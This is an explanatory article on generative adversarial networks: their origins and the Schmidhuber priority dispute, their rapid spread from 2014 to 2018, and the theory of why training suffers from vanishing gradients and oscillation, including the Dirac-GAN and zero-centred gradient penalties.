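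Like a GAN, Niemitalo's idea trains two networks simultaneously with opposed aims. In today's terms it is a conditional GAN without the noise vector, so the same surroundings always give the same patch. Niemitalo never built it and offered no mathematical analysis. An expert who looked at the idea before 2010 told him that training two networks wasn't worthwhile when one could do the job. Goodfellow's friends would later say nearly the same thing in the bar. Niemitalo doubts that Goodfellow knew of the post, and wrote that seeing the GAN tutorial on video in 2017 "totally made my day".

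In 2013, Wei Li, Melvin Gauci and Roderich Gross used a similar contest to model animal behaviour.

### Schmidhuber's claim

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, says the basic idea is his. He put this claim to Goodfellow from the audience during the NIPS tutorial in Barcelona in December 2016. His full argument (Schmidhuber, 2019) rests on two methods from the early 1990s.

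In *artificial curiosity* (1990), one network produces outputs, such as actions, and a second network predicts their effects on the environment. The second network minimises its prediction error and the first maximises it, so the first keeps seeking out situations that the second cannot yet predict. Schmidhuber describes a GAN as the special case in which the effect of an output is 1 if the output belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. The first network is then the generator, the second the discriminator, and the set contains the real pictures. On this account, the idea of training two networks by gradient descent, with each minimising what the other maximises, is 24 years older than the 2014 paper.

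The correspondence is close except in what the discriminator has to predict. In a GAN, the right answer depends on where a picture came from, and the same picture can come from either source. Suppose the data contain pictures A and B equally often, while the generator produces A nine times out of ten. Both pictures are in the data, so under Schmidhuber's rule the effect is always 1. The second network learns to predict 1 for both, and the generator gets no signal to correct its proportions. A GAN's discriminator also trains on real pictures, so it gives A a lower score than B. The analogy could be repaired if the environment answered at random with the right odds, but those odds depend on the distributions of both the data and the generator, and change whenever the generator does.

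*Predictability minimization*, which Schmidhuber published in 1991 and 1992, is a way of learning features. An encoder network turns each input into a set of numbers y₁, y₂ and so on, the *code*. For every number there is a predictor P, which tries to guess it from the others. The two sides compete over the total squared error:

$$V=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(P_i(y_{\text{others}})-y_i)^2\big].$$

The predictors lower V and the encoder raises it. If one number measured the thickness of a digit's strokes and another measured nearly the same thing, a predictor could estimate either from the other. The encoder can prevent this by using the second number for something unrelated, such as slant. Ideally, the numbers end up statistically independent.

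A GAN works in the opposite direction from predictability minimization (PM), turning independent random numbers into data. According to Goodfellow, Schmidhuber reviewed the 2014 paper and asked for GANs to be renamed "inverse PM". Schmidhuber acknowledges that none of the original PM papers mentioned using it as a generative model.

Goodfellow and his co-authors answered in the final version of the paper, where they called predictability minimization the most relevant earlier work on competing networks and listed three differences. First, competition is the only training criterion in a GAN and is sufficient by itself, while in Schmidhuber's method it is an extra term that shapes the hidden units of a network with some other task. Second, Schmidhuber's predictors try to match a number that the encoder tries to make unpredictable, whereas a GAN's generator produces a whole picture that the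 discriminator takes as input. Third, they described a GAN as a minimax game and predictability minimization as an ordinary minimization problem.

The last point was a mistake, which Schmidhuber corrects. The formula shows that the encoder maximises exactly what the predictors minimise. The other two differences still hold.

In March 2017 Goodfellow wrote that he saw no significant connection between the two methods. He added that he had never had trouble acknowledging related methods, such as noise-contrastive estimation. He had also asked the NIPS organisers whether a committee could rule on the complaint, and they told him that no such process existed. He and Schmidhuber then planned a joint paper on the similarities and differences, if they could agree on what those were, but Schmidhuber is the only author of his 2019 paper.

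Much of the quarrel is over what counts as the idea. Schmidhuber was the first to use two networks with opposite objectives, and the 2014 paper should have described his work more accurately. But neither of his methods learns to reproduce a data distribution by training a generator against a classifier that sees both real and generated samples. Niemitalo described most of that approach in 2010. The noise source, the proof about the optimum and the working system appeared together in 2014.

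### The spread, 2014 to 2018

Goodfellow told Bauman that there was noticeable interest in GANs right away, though nothing like what came later. A Stanford course on neural networks for vision covered them as early as January 2015. Theory moved more slowly. In January 2017, Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou wrote that there was still hardly any theory to explain why GAN training was unstable. These were the main steps, with what researchers knew about the failures at the time:

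| Date | Step | Knowledge of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | First GAN paper | The generator may lose its variety if it trains too far ahead of the discriminator |
| November 2014 | Conditional GANs | In December, Goodfellow suggests that the networks may oscillate, without positive evidence |
| June 2015 | LAPGAN | Labels improve the pictures, and nobody is sure why |
| November 2015 | DCGAN | Training is steadier, but part of the network may still collapse in long runs |
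| November 2016 | pix2pix | Several remedies for mode collapse exist, with no agreed cause |
| December 2016 | NIPS tutorial | Goodfellow ranks non-convergence as the largest open problem |
| March 2017 | CycleGAN | Arjovsky and Bottou have begun to explain the vanishing gradients |
| October 2018 | Sale at Christie's | Theorists can prove that some modified GANs converge close to an equilibrium |

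A *conditional GAN* gives both networks an extra input, such as the label "seven". The generator has to produce a picture that fits the label, and the discriminator sees the picture and label together, so a perfect three labelled "seven" counts as a fake. The 2014 paper had suggested this as a simple extension. Unlike a plain GAN, a conditional GAN lets users ask for a particular kind of picture.

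LAPGAN, by Remi Denton, Soumith Chintala and colleagues, was designed to generate higher-resolution images. It generates a very small picture, enlarges it, and uses another GAN to add the detail missing from the blurry enlargement, then repeats this at the next size. Each network after the first only has to add detail, because the coarse layout is already there. Goodfellow considered LAPGAN the first high-quality, high-investment work to follow the original paper, and he thought the wait of about a year was a bit slow.

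DCGAN, by Alec Radford and colleagues, produced pictures in a single pass with a deep convolutional network and a set of design rules that made training more reliable. Goodfellow called it "the corner of the hockey stick", the point at which growth turned sharply upwards. After training on photographs of bedrooms, it generated convincing pictures of them. It also showed that the noise vectors had acquired some meaning. Subtracting the vector for a man without glasses from the vector for a man with glasses, then adding the vector for a woman without glasses, gave a vector that the generator turned into a picture of a woman with glasses. Bauman says artists picked up the method within hours and days of its release.

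A year later, most GANs were at least loosely based on DCGAN, according to Goodfellow's tutorial. The slides, Goodfellow's *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2016), already had separate parts on practical tips and on combining GANs with other methods. In the written version, Goodfellow acknowledged that it was hard to tell how effective some of the tips were, and that many seemed to help in some contexts and hurt in others. GANs produced good pictures of restricted subjects but did worse on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 128 × 128 pixels, few of the generated pictures belonged recognisably to any category. Animals often had the wrong number of body parts, and one cow appeared to stand on two legs and four at once.

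### Translating pictures

Two methods from Berkeley extended GANs beyond producing random samples. One was pix2pix, which Phillip Isola and colleagues presented in November 2016 as a general tool for turning one kind of picture into another, such as satellite photographs into maps or sketches into photographs. It is a conditional GAN that takes a whole picture as its condition. It trains on matched pairs, such as a satellite photograph and a map of the same place. The discriminator receives both the input and the output, so it can reject a map that looks realistic but shows the wrong town. The generator's loss also includes the average pixel-by-pixel difference from the correct picture.

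The pixel term keeps the output close to the right answer but favours blur, which the adversarial loss penalises because real maps and photographs are sharp. Combining the two losses made GANs useful to people with no interest in modelling a distribution, because they could add a discriminator to a network they already had. Researchers did the same to enlarge low-resolution photographs and predict the next frame of a video.

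Matched pairs are often impossible to get. Nobody has photographs of horses and zebras standing in exactly the same pose in the same field. CycleGAN, which Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues released in March 2017, needs only one pile of horse pictures and another of zebra pictures. It trains two generators, G from horses to zebras and F from zebras to horses, each with its own discriminator. A discriminator for zebras is not enough by itself, since G could satisfy it by ignoring the horse and drawing an unrelated zebra. CycleGAN therefore adds a penalty when a picture fails to survive the round trip:

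$$L=L_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_{\text{zebra}})+L_{\text{GAN}}(F,D_{\text{horse}})+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_x\|F(G(x))-x\|_1+\mathbb{E}_y\|G(F(y))-y\|_1\big).$$

Here x is a horse picture, y is a zebra picture, the double bars stand for the total pixel difference, and λ sets the weight of the round-trip penalty. If G produced the same zebra picture for every horse picture, F could not reconstruct the different originals, so the penalty would be large.

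The round trip limits what the generators can discard, but it does not guarantee a faithful translation. G could turn every left-facing horse into a right-facing zebra, as long as F turned it back. The discriminators would not reject the results, because zebras face both ways, and the penalty would be zero. In practice the networks tend to keep poses and backgrounds, much more because of their design than because of the formula.

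Goodfellow told The Batch that this was the one large category of uses he had not foreseen. Mode collapse was also less of a problem here. According to the tutorial, it often restricted GANs to tasks with many acceptable answers, where finding a few was enough. A plain GAN that always draws the same zebra is useless, but a translator that turns horses into zebras gets variety from its input photographs, and most users want only one good zebra image for each horse.

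### Papers, variants and an auction

Of the works Goodfellow cites in the tutorial that use or analyse GANs, two date from 2014, four from 2015 and 18 from 2016. These counts are only a rough guide, because he said he had left out many excellent papers, and a talk given in December 2016 would naturally favour recent work. Still, the jump from four to 18 fits his memory of DCGAN as the turning point. The 2016 papers also cover a much wider range of uses than the earlier ones, including image editing, generating pictures from captions, and imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from examples.

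In February 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that there were hundreds of GAN-related papers. New variants were appearing so quickly that Avinash Hindupur kept a public list of them called the GAN Zoo. The number of named variants is a poor measure of progress, though, because some differed from an existing GAN only in the loss function, and a new name was no evidence that a method worked better than an older one.

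By then, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had called GANs "the coolest idea in deep learning in the last 20 years", and the magazine predicted that future historians would probably see them as a big step towards machines with a human-like consciousness. In the same article, Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington called GANs temperamental and said their two networks are difficult to calibrate.

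In October 2018, Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry portrait of a fictional man, for $432,500. The French art collective Obvious had made it with a GAN trained on 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 19th century. The sale shows how far GANs had spread but not how well they worked, since a generator that produced one striking portrait and a thousand failures would have been enough.

### Why so quickly?

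The pictures were probably the biggest reason GANs spread so quickly. People generally regarded GAN samples as better than those of other methods, and could see the difference without understanding the mathematics. In 2016, Goodfellow still described the reason for their sharpness as "not entirely clear". Variety is much harder to see, because a reader looking at 64 sharp pictures of bedrooms can't tell which kinds of bedroom the generator never makes. The samples in papers therefore showed the method's strength, while its main weakness was easy to miss.

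GANs were also easy to start working with, because a GAN consists of two ordinary networks and a classifier's loss, and by 2014 researchers had good software and plenty of experience with classifiers. A reviewer of the original paper by Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the recent success of such networks mostly to fast graphics cards, plentiful labelled data and a better understanding of how to make gradient descent work. GANs benefited from the graphics cards and the understanding of gradient descent, and they needed no labels. Getting a GAN to work well was harder. Goodfellow strongly recommended directly copying the published code for one remedy for mode collapse, because small changes to the remedy's definition caused large drops in performance.

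Because training a GAN doesn't require computing a likelihood, the generator could be almost any network whose output changes smoothly with its weights. It was also fast, since it produced its whole output in one pass. WaveNet, the leading audio model of 2016, generated sound one value at a time and needed two minutes of computation for each second of speech.

But a likelihood is also a score, and without one, researchers had no agreed way to show that a new GAN was worse than an old one. They could present a new variant with a page of attractive pictures, and sceptics had little evidence to use against it. That must have helped the number of variants grow, though it is hard to say by how much.

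GANs also spread because they could be useful in *semi-supervised learning*, even if the pictures they generated were poor. Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones, and the share of new pictures it classifies correctly gives an objective score. The GAN version gives the discriminator one output for each real category and one more for "fake". The discriminator can then learn from unlabelled photographs too, since each must belong to one of the real categories. By late 2016 this method held the record on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers, with between 20 and 8,000 labels instead of the usual 50,000 or more.

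Researchers also had few attractive alternatives, Goodfellow told Bauman. He had expected GANs to be popular for about a year, and was surprised less by their popularity than by how long it lasted. They stayed popular for at least five years, in a field where a leading method often lasts one or two. In 2024, the conference that had accepted the paper ten years earlier gave it a Test of Time award. Co-author David Warde-Farley delivered the talk and gave much of the credit to the lab and its software. GANs had lost their lead in image generation by then, but Goodfellow pointed out that many of the systems that replaced them still use adversarial training as a component.

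## Why can a better discriminator stop the generator learning?

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, pointed out that the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator gets better. It therefore doesn't work to train the discriminator as far as possible before each generator step. The 2014 theory suggests this method because the generator's minimax loss measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence when the discriminator is at its optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed saturation and switched to the non-saturating loss, but the updates tended to get worse with that loss too.

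At the optimum, the discriminator's loss should equal 2 log 2 minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. If the distributions overlap, even the best discriminator makes some mistakes, so its loss stays above zero. But when Arjovsky and Bottou trained a discriminator for long enough against a fixed generator, its loss fell to practically zero. The divergence must then be at its maximum, log 2, which means that the two distributions have essentially no overlap, even when the generated samples look good.

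### Thin surfaces in a large space

A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Suppose a camera photographs a cup on a turntable. Each picture depends on one number, the cup's angle, so the pictures form a curve through this space. If the lamp moves too, the pictures depend on two numbers and form a surface. Mathematicians call such shapes *manifolds*, whatever their dimension. Photographs in general vary in many more ways than this, but in far fewer ways than they have pixels, since changing every pixel independently produces static. Arjovsky and Bottou relied on earlier research, rather than a proof of their own, for the claim that real images lie close to a low-dimensional manifold.

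A typical GAN of the time turned about 100 random numbers, called z, into a 64 × 64 colour picture, which has 12,288 values. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the generator is built from the usual layers, its outputs lie on a collection of manifolds that have no more dimensions than z, and so take up no volume in the space of pictures. This needed a proof because some functions can fill a space that has more dimensions than their input. A Peano curve, for example, is a continuous line that fills an entire square.

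The two surfaces are extremely unlikely to coincide. Two curves on a page usually cross at separate points, and if they overlapped along a stretch, the slightest nudge would end the overlap. Two sheets of paper in a room meet along a line, which has no area. Arjovsky and Bottou proved more generally that after an arbitrarily small random shift, two such manifolds either miss each other or meet only in a set of lower dimension. If each distribution has a density on its own surface, the probability that a sample lands where the surfaces meet is zero.

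Training pulls the generator's surface towards the data instead of shifting it at random, but this result still applies unless the generator matches part of the data's surface exactly. Almost any remaining error in position would separate the two surfaces again.

### A perfect discriminator with no slope

Suppose the two surfaces do not touch and the smallest distance between them is δ. Arjovsky and Bottou put a margin of thickness δ/3 around each surface and defined a discriminator that outputs 1 throughout the data's margin and 0 throughout the generator's, and changes smoothly in between. It classifies every picture correctly with complete confidence, so no discriminator can score higher. It is also flat around every real picture and every fake. If the surfaces cross, the margins must get thinner near the crossing, but the construction works everywhere else.

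The generator learns only from the slope of the discriminator's output at the generated pictures. If the output is flat there, a slightly better picture gets the same score of 0 as a slightly worse one, and backpropagation returns a gradient of zero.

A trained discriminator only approximates this perfect one, so Arjovsky and Bottou also calculated a limit for the approximate case. Let θ stand for the generator's weights. Let ε be the largest difference between the real discriminator and the perfect flat one, counting both the output and its slope. M measures how strongly the generated pictures respond to changes in θ. For the minimax loss,

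$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]\big\|<M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The gradient is the discriminator's slope times the generator's response, divided by 1 − D. The slope is at most ε and 1 − D is at least 1 − ε, so if the generator's response is at most M, the gradient is at most Mε/(1 − ε). That limit is about 0.0101M when ε is 0.01, and about a tenth of that when ε is 0.001. Training the discriminator close to its flat optimum improves its estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence but leaves the generator almost no gradient to learn from.

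### Two parallel lines

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example of a generator with one adjustable weight, t. The real data are points (0, z), where z is a random number between 0 and 1, so they form a vertical line segment. The generator outputs points (t, z), which form a parallel segment at distance t. It only has to learn that t should be 0.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 whether the distance t between the lines is 10 or 0.001, and it drops to zero only when t is exactly 0. The KL divergence is infinite in both directions unless t is 0. Gradient descent cannot work on any of these quantities, because none of them changes as the lines get closer. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, equals t. It became the basis of a well-known remedy.

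### A new discriminator against a frozen generator

To test the theory on pictures, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training set). At each stage they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. Its error fell rapidly even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose pictures they considered remarkably good.

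They also measured the gradient the generator would have received from the minimax loss. After 4,000 discriminator updates, it had shrunk to as little as about a hundred-thousandth of its original size.

This is strong evidence that a discriminator can separate real from generated pictures almost perfectly, and that the minimax gradient vanishes when it does. It is weaker evidence for the geometric explanation, because a consistent flaw in the texture of the generated pictures would let a discriminator separate them just as quickly, whatever the dimension of the surfaces. Ordinary training also stops well before the discriminator becomes this accurate.

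### What the non-saturating loss minimises

When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated the measurement with the non-saturating loss, the gradients grew quickly instead of vanishing and became noisier, except with the DCGAN that had already converged. Updates with these gradients made the pictures noticeably worse.

To find out what this loss minimises, one can split it into two parts:

$$-\log D=\log\frac{1-D}{D}-\log(1-D).$$

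For the optimal discriminator, (1 − D)/D equals p_g/p_data, so the average of the first part over generated pictures is KL(p_g‖p_data). The second part is the minimax loss with its sign reversed, and its gradient is that of −2 JSD. With the discriminator held fixed during the update, the generator therefore follows the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})-2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g,p_{\text{data}}).$$

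The KL divergence in this direction penalises implausible pictures far more than missing ones, and subtracting the symmetric Jensen-Shannon divergence should not reverse this. Arjovsky and Bottou thought this explained why GANs are commonly observed to produce good-looking pictures but leave out parts of the data. But the minus sign bothered them because it appeared to push the two distributions apart, "which seems like a fault in the update".

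*Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) showed that the sign is harmless. If m is the equal mixture of p_g and p_data, the whole expression simplifies to 2 KL(m‖p_data), which is never negative and is zero only when p_g and p_data are identical.

The earlier example shows how strong the preference is. The broad model fills the gap between two modes, while the narrow model assigns almost no probability to one of them.

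| Model | KL(model‖data) | Jensen-Shannon | KL − 2 JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2.09 | 0.25 | 1.59 |
| Narrow | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The broad model's Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 1.3 times the narrow model's, but its combined score is more than six times as high. A generator that cannot match the data exactly will therefore usually get a better (lower) score by leaving out a mode of the data than by producing implausible pictures.

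Shannon and colleagues checked the result by fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of two. Training with the minimax loss ended near the minimum of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and training with the non-saturating loss ended near the minimum of the new divergence. The 2014 paper's remark that both losses have the same fixed point is therefore true only if the generator can match the data. However, Shannon and colleagues saw no substantial preference for a few modes in StyleGAN, a high-quality face generator from 2019 that uses the non-saturating loss with a gradient penalty, so the divergence alone does not determine how much variety a GAN loses.

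This analysis also makes a different assumption from the geometric one. Its formula requires two distributions whose densities overlap. If the distributions lie on thin surfaces that barely meet, the KL divergence is infinite and provides no gradient.

### Why the gradients become noisy

Arjovsky and Bottou used a different argument for the −log D loss. Its gradient contains the discriminator's slope divided by its output. When the discriminator is nearly perfect, both are almost zero at the generated pictures, so a small error in either can change the ratio greatly. For example, a slope of 0.002 divided by an output of 0.001 is 2, but divided by 0.0001 it is 20.

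They modelled the errors in the output and in the slope as independent Gaussian noise. The ratio then follows a *Cauchy distribution*, which has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. Averaging over a larger batch would not improve the update, because the mean of a thousand independent Cauchy draws is as widely scattered as a single draw.

Arjovsky and Bottou acknowledged that independence was too strong an assumption. In a real discriminator, the output and the slope are closely linked. If a is the discriminator's logit, then

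$$\frac{\nabla D}{D}=(1-D)\,\nabla a.$$

The tiny denominator cancels, and for an obvious fake the result is almost exactly the slope of the logit. The infinite variance therefore comes from the noise model rather than from real GANs. But a discriminator that is very confident on both sides of a narrow gap needs a steep logit somewhere in the gap, which could explain the large, noisy gradients in the experiment without infinite variance.

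### Learning where the divergence is flat

In *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, including Goodfellow, objected to treating GAN training as minimising a divergence. They argued that the Jensen-Shannon divergence usefully describes the equilibrium, but that the networks can reach it by many routes, most of which do not reduce the divergence at every step. They also complained that critics of the "traditional" GAN often meant the minimax version, while DCGAN and most other published code used the non-saturating loss.

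For example, suppose the real data and the fakes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the real data centred at 0 and the fakes at 6. The optimal discriminator's logit is then 18 − 6x, a straight line with a slope of −6. At the centre of the fakes the logit is −18, so D is about 0.000000015 and its graph looks flat. The size of the gradient there is about 0.00000009 with the minimax loss and almost exactly 6 with the non-saturating loss.

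Fedus and colleagues also tested the parallel lines experimentally. They placed the real data on a straight line in a high-dimensional space and gave the generator its own line, with adjustable position and direction. In one demonstration, the generator's line started parallel to the data. The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives no useful gradient in this case, yet a GAN with the non-saturating loss moved its line onto the data, which is enough to refute the claim that such a GAN cannot learn this task. The gradient did not vanish in these experiments, even though the discriminator made five updates for each generator update.

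Shannon and colleagues later answered the argument about the bell curves. The non-saturating loss follows a different divergence, which has no upper limit, so it can still have a steep gradient when the curves are far apart. The large gradient is therefore not evidence against divergence minimisation in general. Their answer does not apply to the parallel lines, where this divergence is infinite at every distance except zero and so also gives the generator no direction.

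Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues had already objected, in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017), that the divergence view assumes an optimal discriminator at every step, which real training never has. They showed that this assumption is unnecessary for the idealised game, which is convex for one player and concave for the other. If both players take suitable gradient steps, their time-averaged strategies approach an equilibrium. The proof does not cover deep networks.

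Fedus and colleagues' experiments also support part of the original warning. The non-saturating GAN fitted the data worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10. Its fit could also worsen as they added dimensions. On real images, they saw some cases of severe mode collapse without a gradient penalty. Overtraining the discriminator can evidently do harm even when the gradient does not vanish.

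### What survives of the 2017 argument

The argument is weakest where it moves from a perfect discriminator to a flat one. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a flat perfect discriminator exists, but a discriminator can be just as accurate without being flat. In the example of the parallel lines, a discriminator's output could fall steadily from 1 at the data to 0 at the generator's line. This discriminator would classify every point correctly, and its gradient would point straight at the data.

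Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) made this objection precise in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*. With a finite training set, the loss depends only on the discriminator's values at the training pictures, so it does not determine the discriminator's slope around them. That slope depends on the network's architecture and training. They proved that it is well defined almost everywhere for infinitely wide versions of standard networks.

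They also explained why the generator can still learn when the divergence is constant. In the parallel-lines example, the divergence stays at log 2 as t changes because one perfect discriminator replaces another. But the generator's update treats the current discriminator as fixed, so the generator can still follow that discriminator's slope.

A small change to the minimax loss can keep the generator's gradient from vanishing. In *MonoFlow*, Yi, Zhu and Liu (2023) trained a DCGAN on MNIST and added a constant to the logit in the generator's loss, leaving the discriminator's training unchanged. With a constant of 3 or 5, the generator began to produce plausible digits. For a fake that the discriminator scores at D = 0.01, adding 5 increases the size of the loss's slope with respect to the logit from 0.01 to 0.60. The discriminator already contained information the generator could learn from,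 but the original loss scaled the gradient down to almost nothing.

Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom (2019), in *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks*, concluded that the non-saturating loss reduced vanishing gradients without completely solving the problem. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) still describes a steep boundary between the real and generated distributions, with gradients close to zero around the generated samples. In 2017, Arjovsky and Bottou proposed reducing the problem by blurring both distributions with random noise so that they overlap. With too little noise, the distributions barely overlap, while too much makes the generator learn a noisy version of the data. The best amount depends partly on how far apart the distributions are, which changes as the generator learns.

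## Why does training circle instead of settling?

A GAN can fail to settle even when a strong gradient points towards the data. The generator can reach the right answer, and the discriminator can then immediately push it away again. Goodfellow raised this possibility in 2014, and four years later researchers described a GAN small enough to follow the whole process by hand.

### Two networks, two gradients

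When gradient descent minimizes one fixed loss, every sufficiently small step lowers that loss, so the weights cannot return to an earlier point. In a GAN, no single quantity has to fall at every step, so the weights can loop.

Let θ stand for the generator's weights, ψ for the discriminator's, and L for a loss that the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises. The *gradient vector field* assigns an arrow to every setting of the weights, showing where both networks would move next:

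$$v(\theta,\psi)=\begin{pmatrix}-\nabla_\theta L\\ \nabla_\psi L\end{pmatrix}.$$

At an equilibrium the arrow has zero length. Whether training gets there from nearby depends on how the arrows change around that point. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of those rates of change. Each of its *eigenvalues* is a complex number −a + bi, where a is the rate at which a small displacement from the equilibrium shrinks and b is the rate at which it rotates. If a is positive for every eigenvalue, training converges locally, meaning from any starting point close enough to the equilibrium. If some a is negative, the displacement grows. If every a is zero, the displacement may circle forever.

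GAN training can circle because the two networks have opposing losses. When gradient descent minimizes a single loss, changing one weight affects a second weight's slope exactly as much as changing the second affects the first's. The matrix of these effects is therefore symmetric, so it has only real eigenvalues and produces no rotation. In a zero-sum game, the entries that link the two networks come in pairs with opposite signs, so the matrix can have complex eigenvalues, which produce rotation.

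Rotation also limits the learning rate. If both networks take a step of size h at the same time, the displacement shrinks only if

$$h<\frac{2a}{a^2+b^2}.$$

When a is 0.01, the learning rate must stay below about 0.02 if b is 1, and below 0.0002 if b is 10. In 2017, Lars Mescheder and colleagues had observed GANs with eigenvalues close to pure rotation, but that did not settle whether rotation was the root cause of unstable training.

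### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) examines this question using a GAN with one weight in each network. All the real data lie at 0, and the generator always outputs the number θ, so it matches the data when θ = 0. The discriminator gives any point x the score ψx, a straight line with slope ψ, and a high score means "fake". The example is called the Dirac-GAN because a distribution concentrated on one point is called a Dirac distribution.

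In the simplest version, the loss is L = ψθ. The two weights then move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\psi,\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt}=\theta.$$

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. But the rate of change of θ² + ψ² is 2θ(−ψ) + 2ψθ, which is always zero. The distance from the equilibrium therefore stays constant, and the pair of weights moves round a circle. (The eigenvalues are ±i, which is pure rotation.)

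Suppose the generator starts at 1 and the discriminator starts flat. The discriminator tilts to mark the right-hand side as fake, which pushes the generator left towards the data. The slope keeps getting steeper while the generator is on the right, so it is steepest when the generator reaches 0, and the generator overshoots. The discriminator must then flatten before it can tilt the other way, and by the time it is flat the generator is at −1.

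Steps of a fixed size make this worse. If both networks take steps of 0.1 at the same time, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, so after 100 steps the distance is 1.64 times as large. A lower learning rate slows the outward spiral without reversing it. If the networks take turns instead, the weights stay in a closed loop, and no fixed ratio of discriminator updates to generator updates makes them converge.

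Changing the loss doesn't help much. With the 2014 minimax loss, θ² + ψ² still stays constant in continuous time. Training with the non-saturating loss converges in continuous time, but the distance to the equilibrium shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, so getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as long. With simultaneous steps of a fixed size, training with this loss doesn't converge at all.

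A straight-line discriminator can separate two points as well as any other function. Mescheder and colleagues showed that, with the logistic loss, the best straight line still recovers the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

### How a zero-centred penalty stops the rotation

When the generator is exactly on target, L is 0 whatever the slope of the discriminator. The discriminator gains nothing by flattening out, so it keeps the slope left over from the chase, and that slope pushes the generator away. One can fix this by charging the discriminator for its slope. Subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from its objective changes its movement to

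$$\frac{d\psi}{dt}=\theta-\gamma\psi.$$

The slope now decays unless a difference between the real data and the fakes keeps it up. The penalty acts like friction on a pendulum, and because it vanishes when ψ is 0, it leaves the equilibrium where it was. Here is the same run with and without it, using simultaneous steps of 0.1 and γ = 1:

| Steps | θ, no penalty | ψ, no penalty | Distance | θ, penalty | ψ, penalty | Distance |
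|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 | −0.19 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.64 | −0.007 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

After 100 steps, the penalised GAN has closed about 99% of the distance to equilibrium. The eigenvalues are −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1), so the rotation disappears at γ = 2. Raising γ further slows convergence: at γ = 10, one component of the displacement shrinks at a rate of only about 0.1, compared with 1 at γ = 2.

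For pictures, the slope becomes the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the pixels. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions of the penalty, which differ only in where they measure this gradient:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big],\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big].$$

Both are *zero-centred*, meaning they push the gradient towards zero. They simplify a penalty that Kevin Roth and colleagues had derived in 2017 as an approximation to adding noise. If the real pictures lie on a thin surface and the generator already matches them, the ordinary loss does not limit how steeply the score changes in directions leading off the surface. Any such slope pushes the generator off the surface, and R1 and R2 penalise that slope.

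WGAN-GP, a version of the Wasserstein GAN, uses a different gradient penalty. The Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic whose limited slope lets it estimate the Wasserstein distance. WGAN-GP's penalty is *one-centred*, which means it pushes that slope towards a size of 1. At the Dirac-GAN's equilibrium the slope has to be 0, but the penalty makes a positive slope more positive and a negative slope more negative. The steps never become small, so the weights cannot settle.

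### Data that are spread out

A year earlier, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) had proved a seemingly opposite result in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*. Under certain conditions, an ordinary GAN with no penalty does converge once it is close enough to a good equilibrium. This was surprising because the loss can curve the wrong way for the generator even when both networks are linear. At the equilibrium, however, the discriminator gives every input the same score, so every generator has the same loss and the wrong curvature disappears. All the damping then has to come from the discriminator's curvature.

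The Dirac-GAN shows where this curvature comes from. Suppose that the real data and the fakes each form a bell curve with standard deviation σ, instead of sitting at single points. With the logistic loss, the Jacobian at the equilibrium becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-\tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-right entry acts as friction, as γ does in the penalty. Even when the generator is exactly right, a sloping discriminator misclassifies samples on both sides of zero with high confidence, and the logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes. The loss therefore pushes the discriminator to flatten, but this effect disappears as σ shrinks to zero.

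This is also why adding noise to the images stabilises training. Arjovsky and Bottou had suggested noise to make the two distributions overlap, but in the Dirac-GAN it also damps the rotation. The Wasserstein GAN gets no such benefit from spread-out data, because its loss is linear and so has no curvature. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that its training could circle indefinitely even when the data filled an interval.

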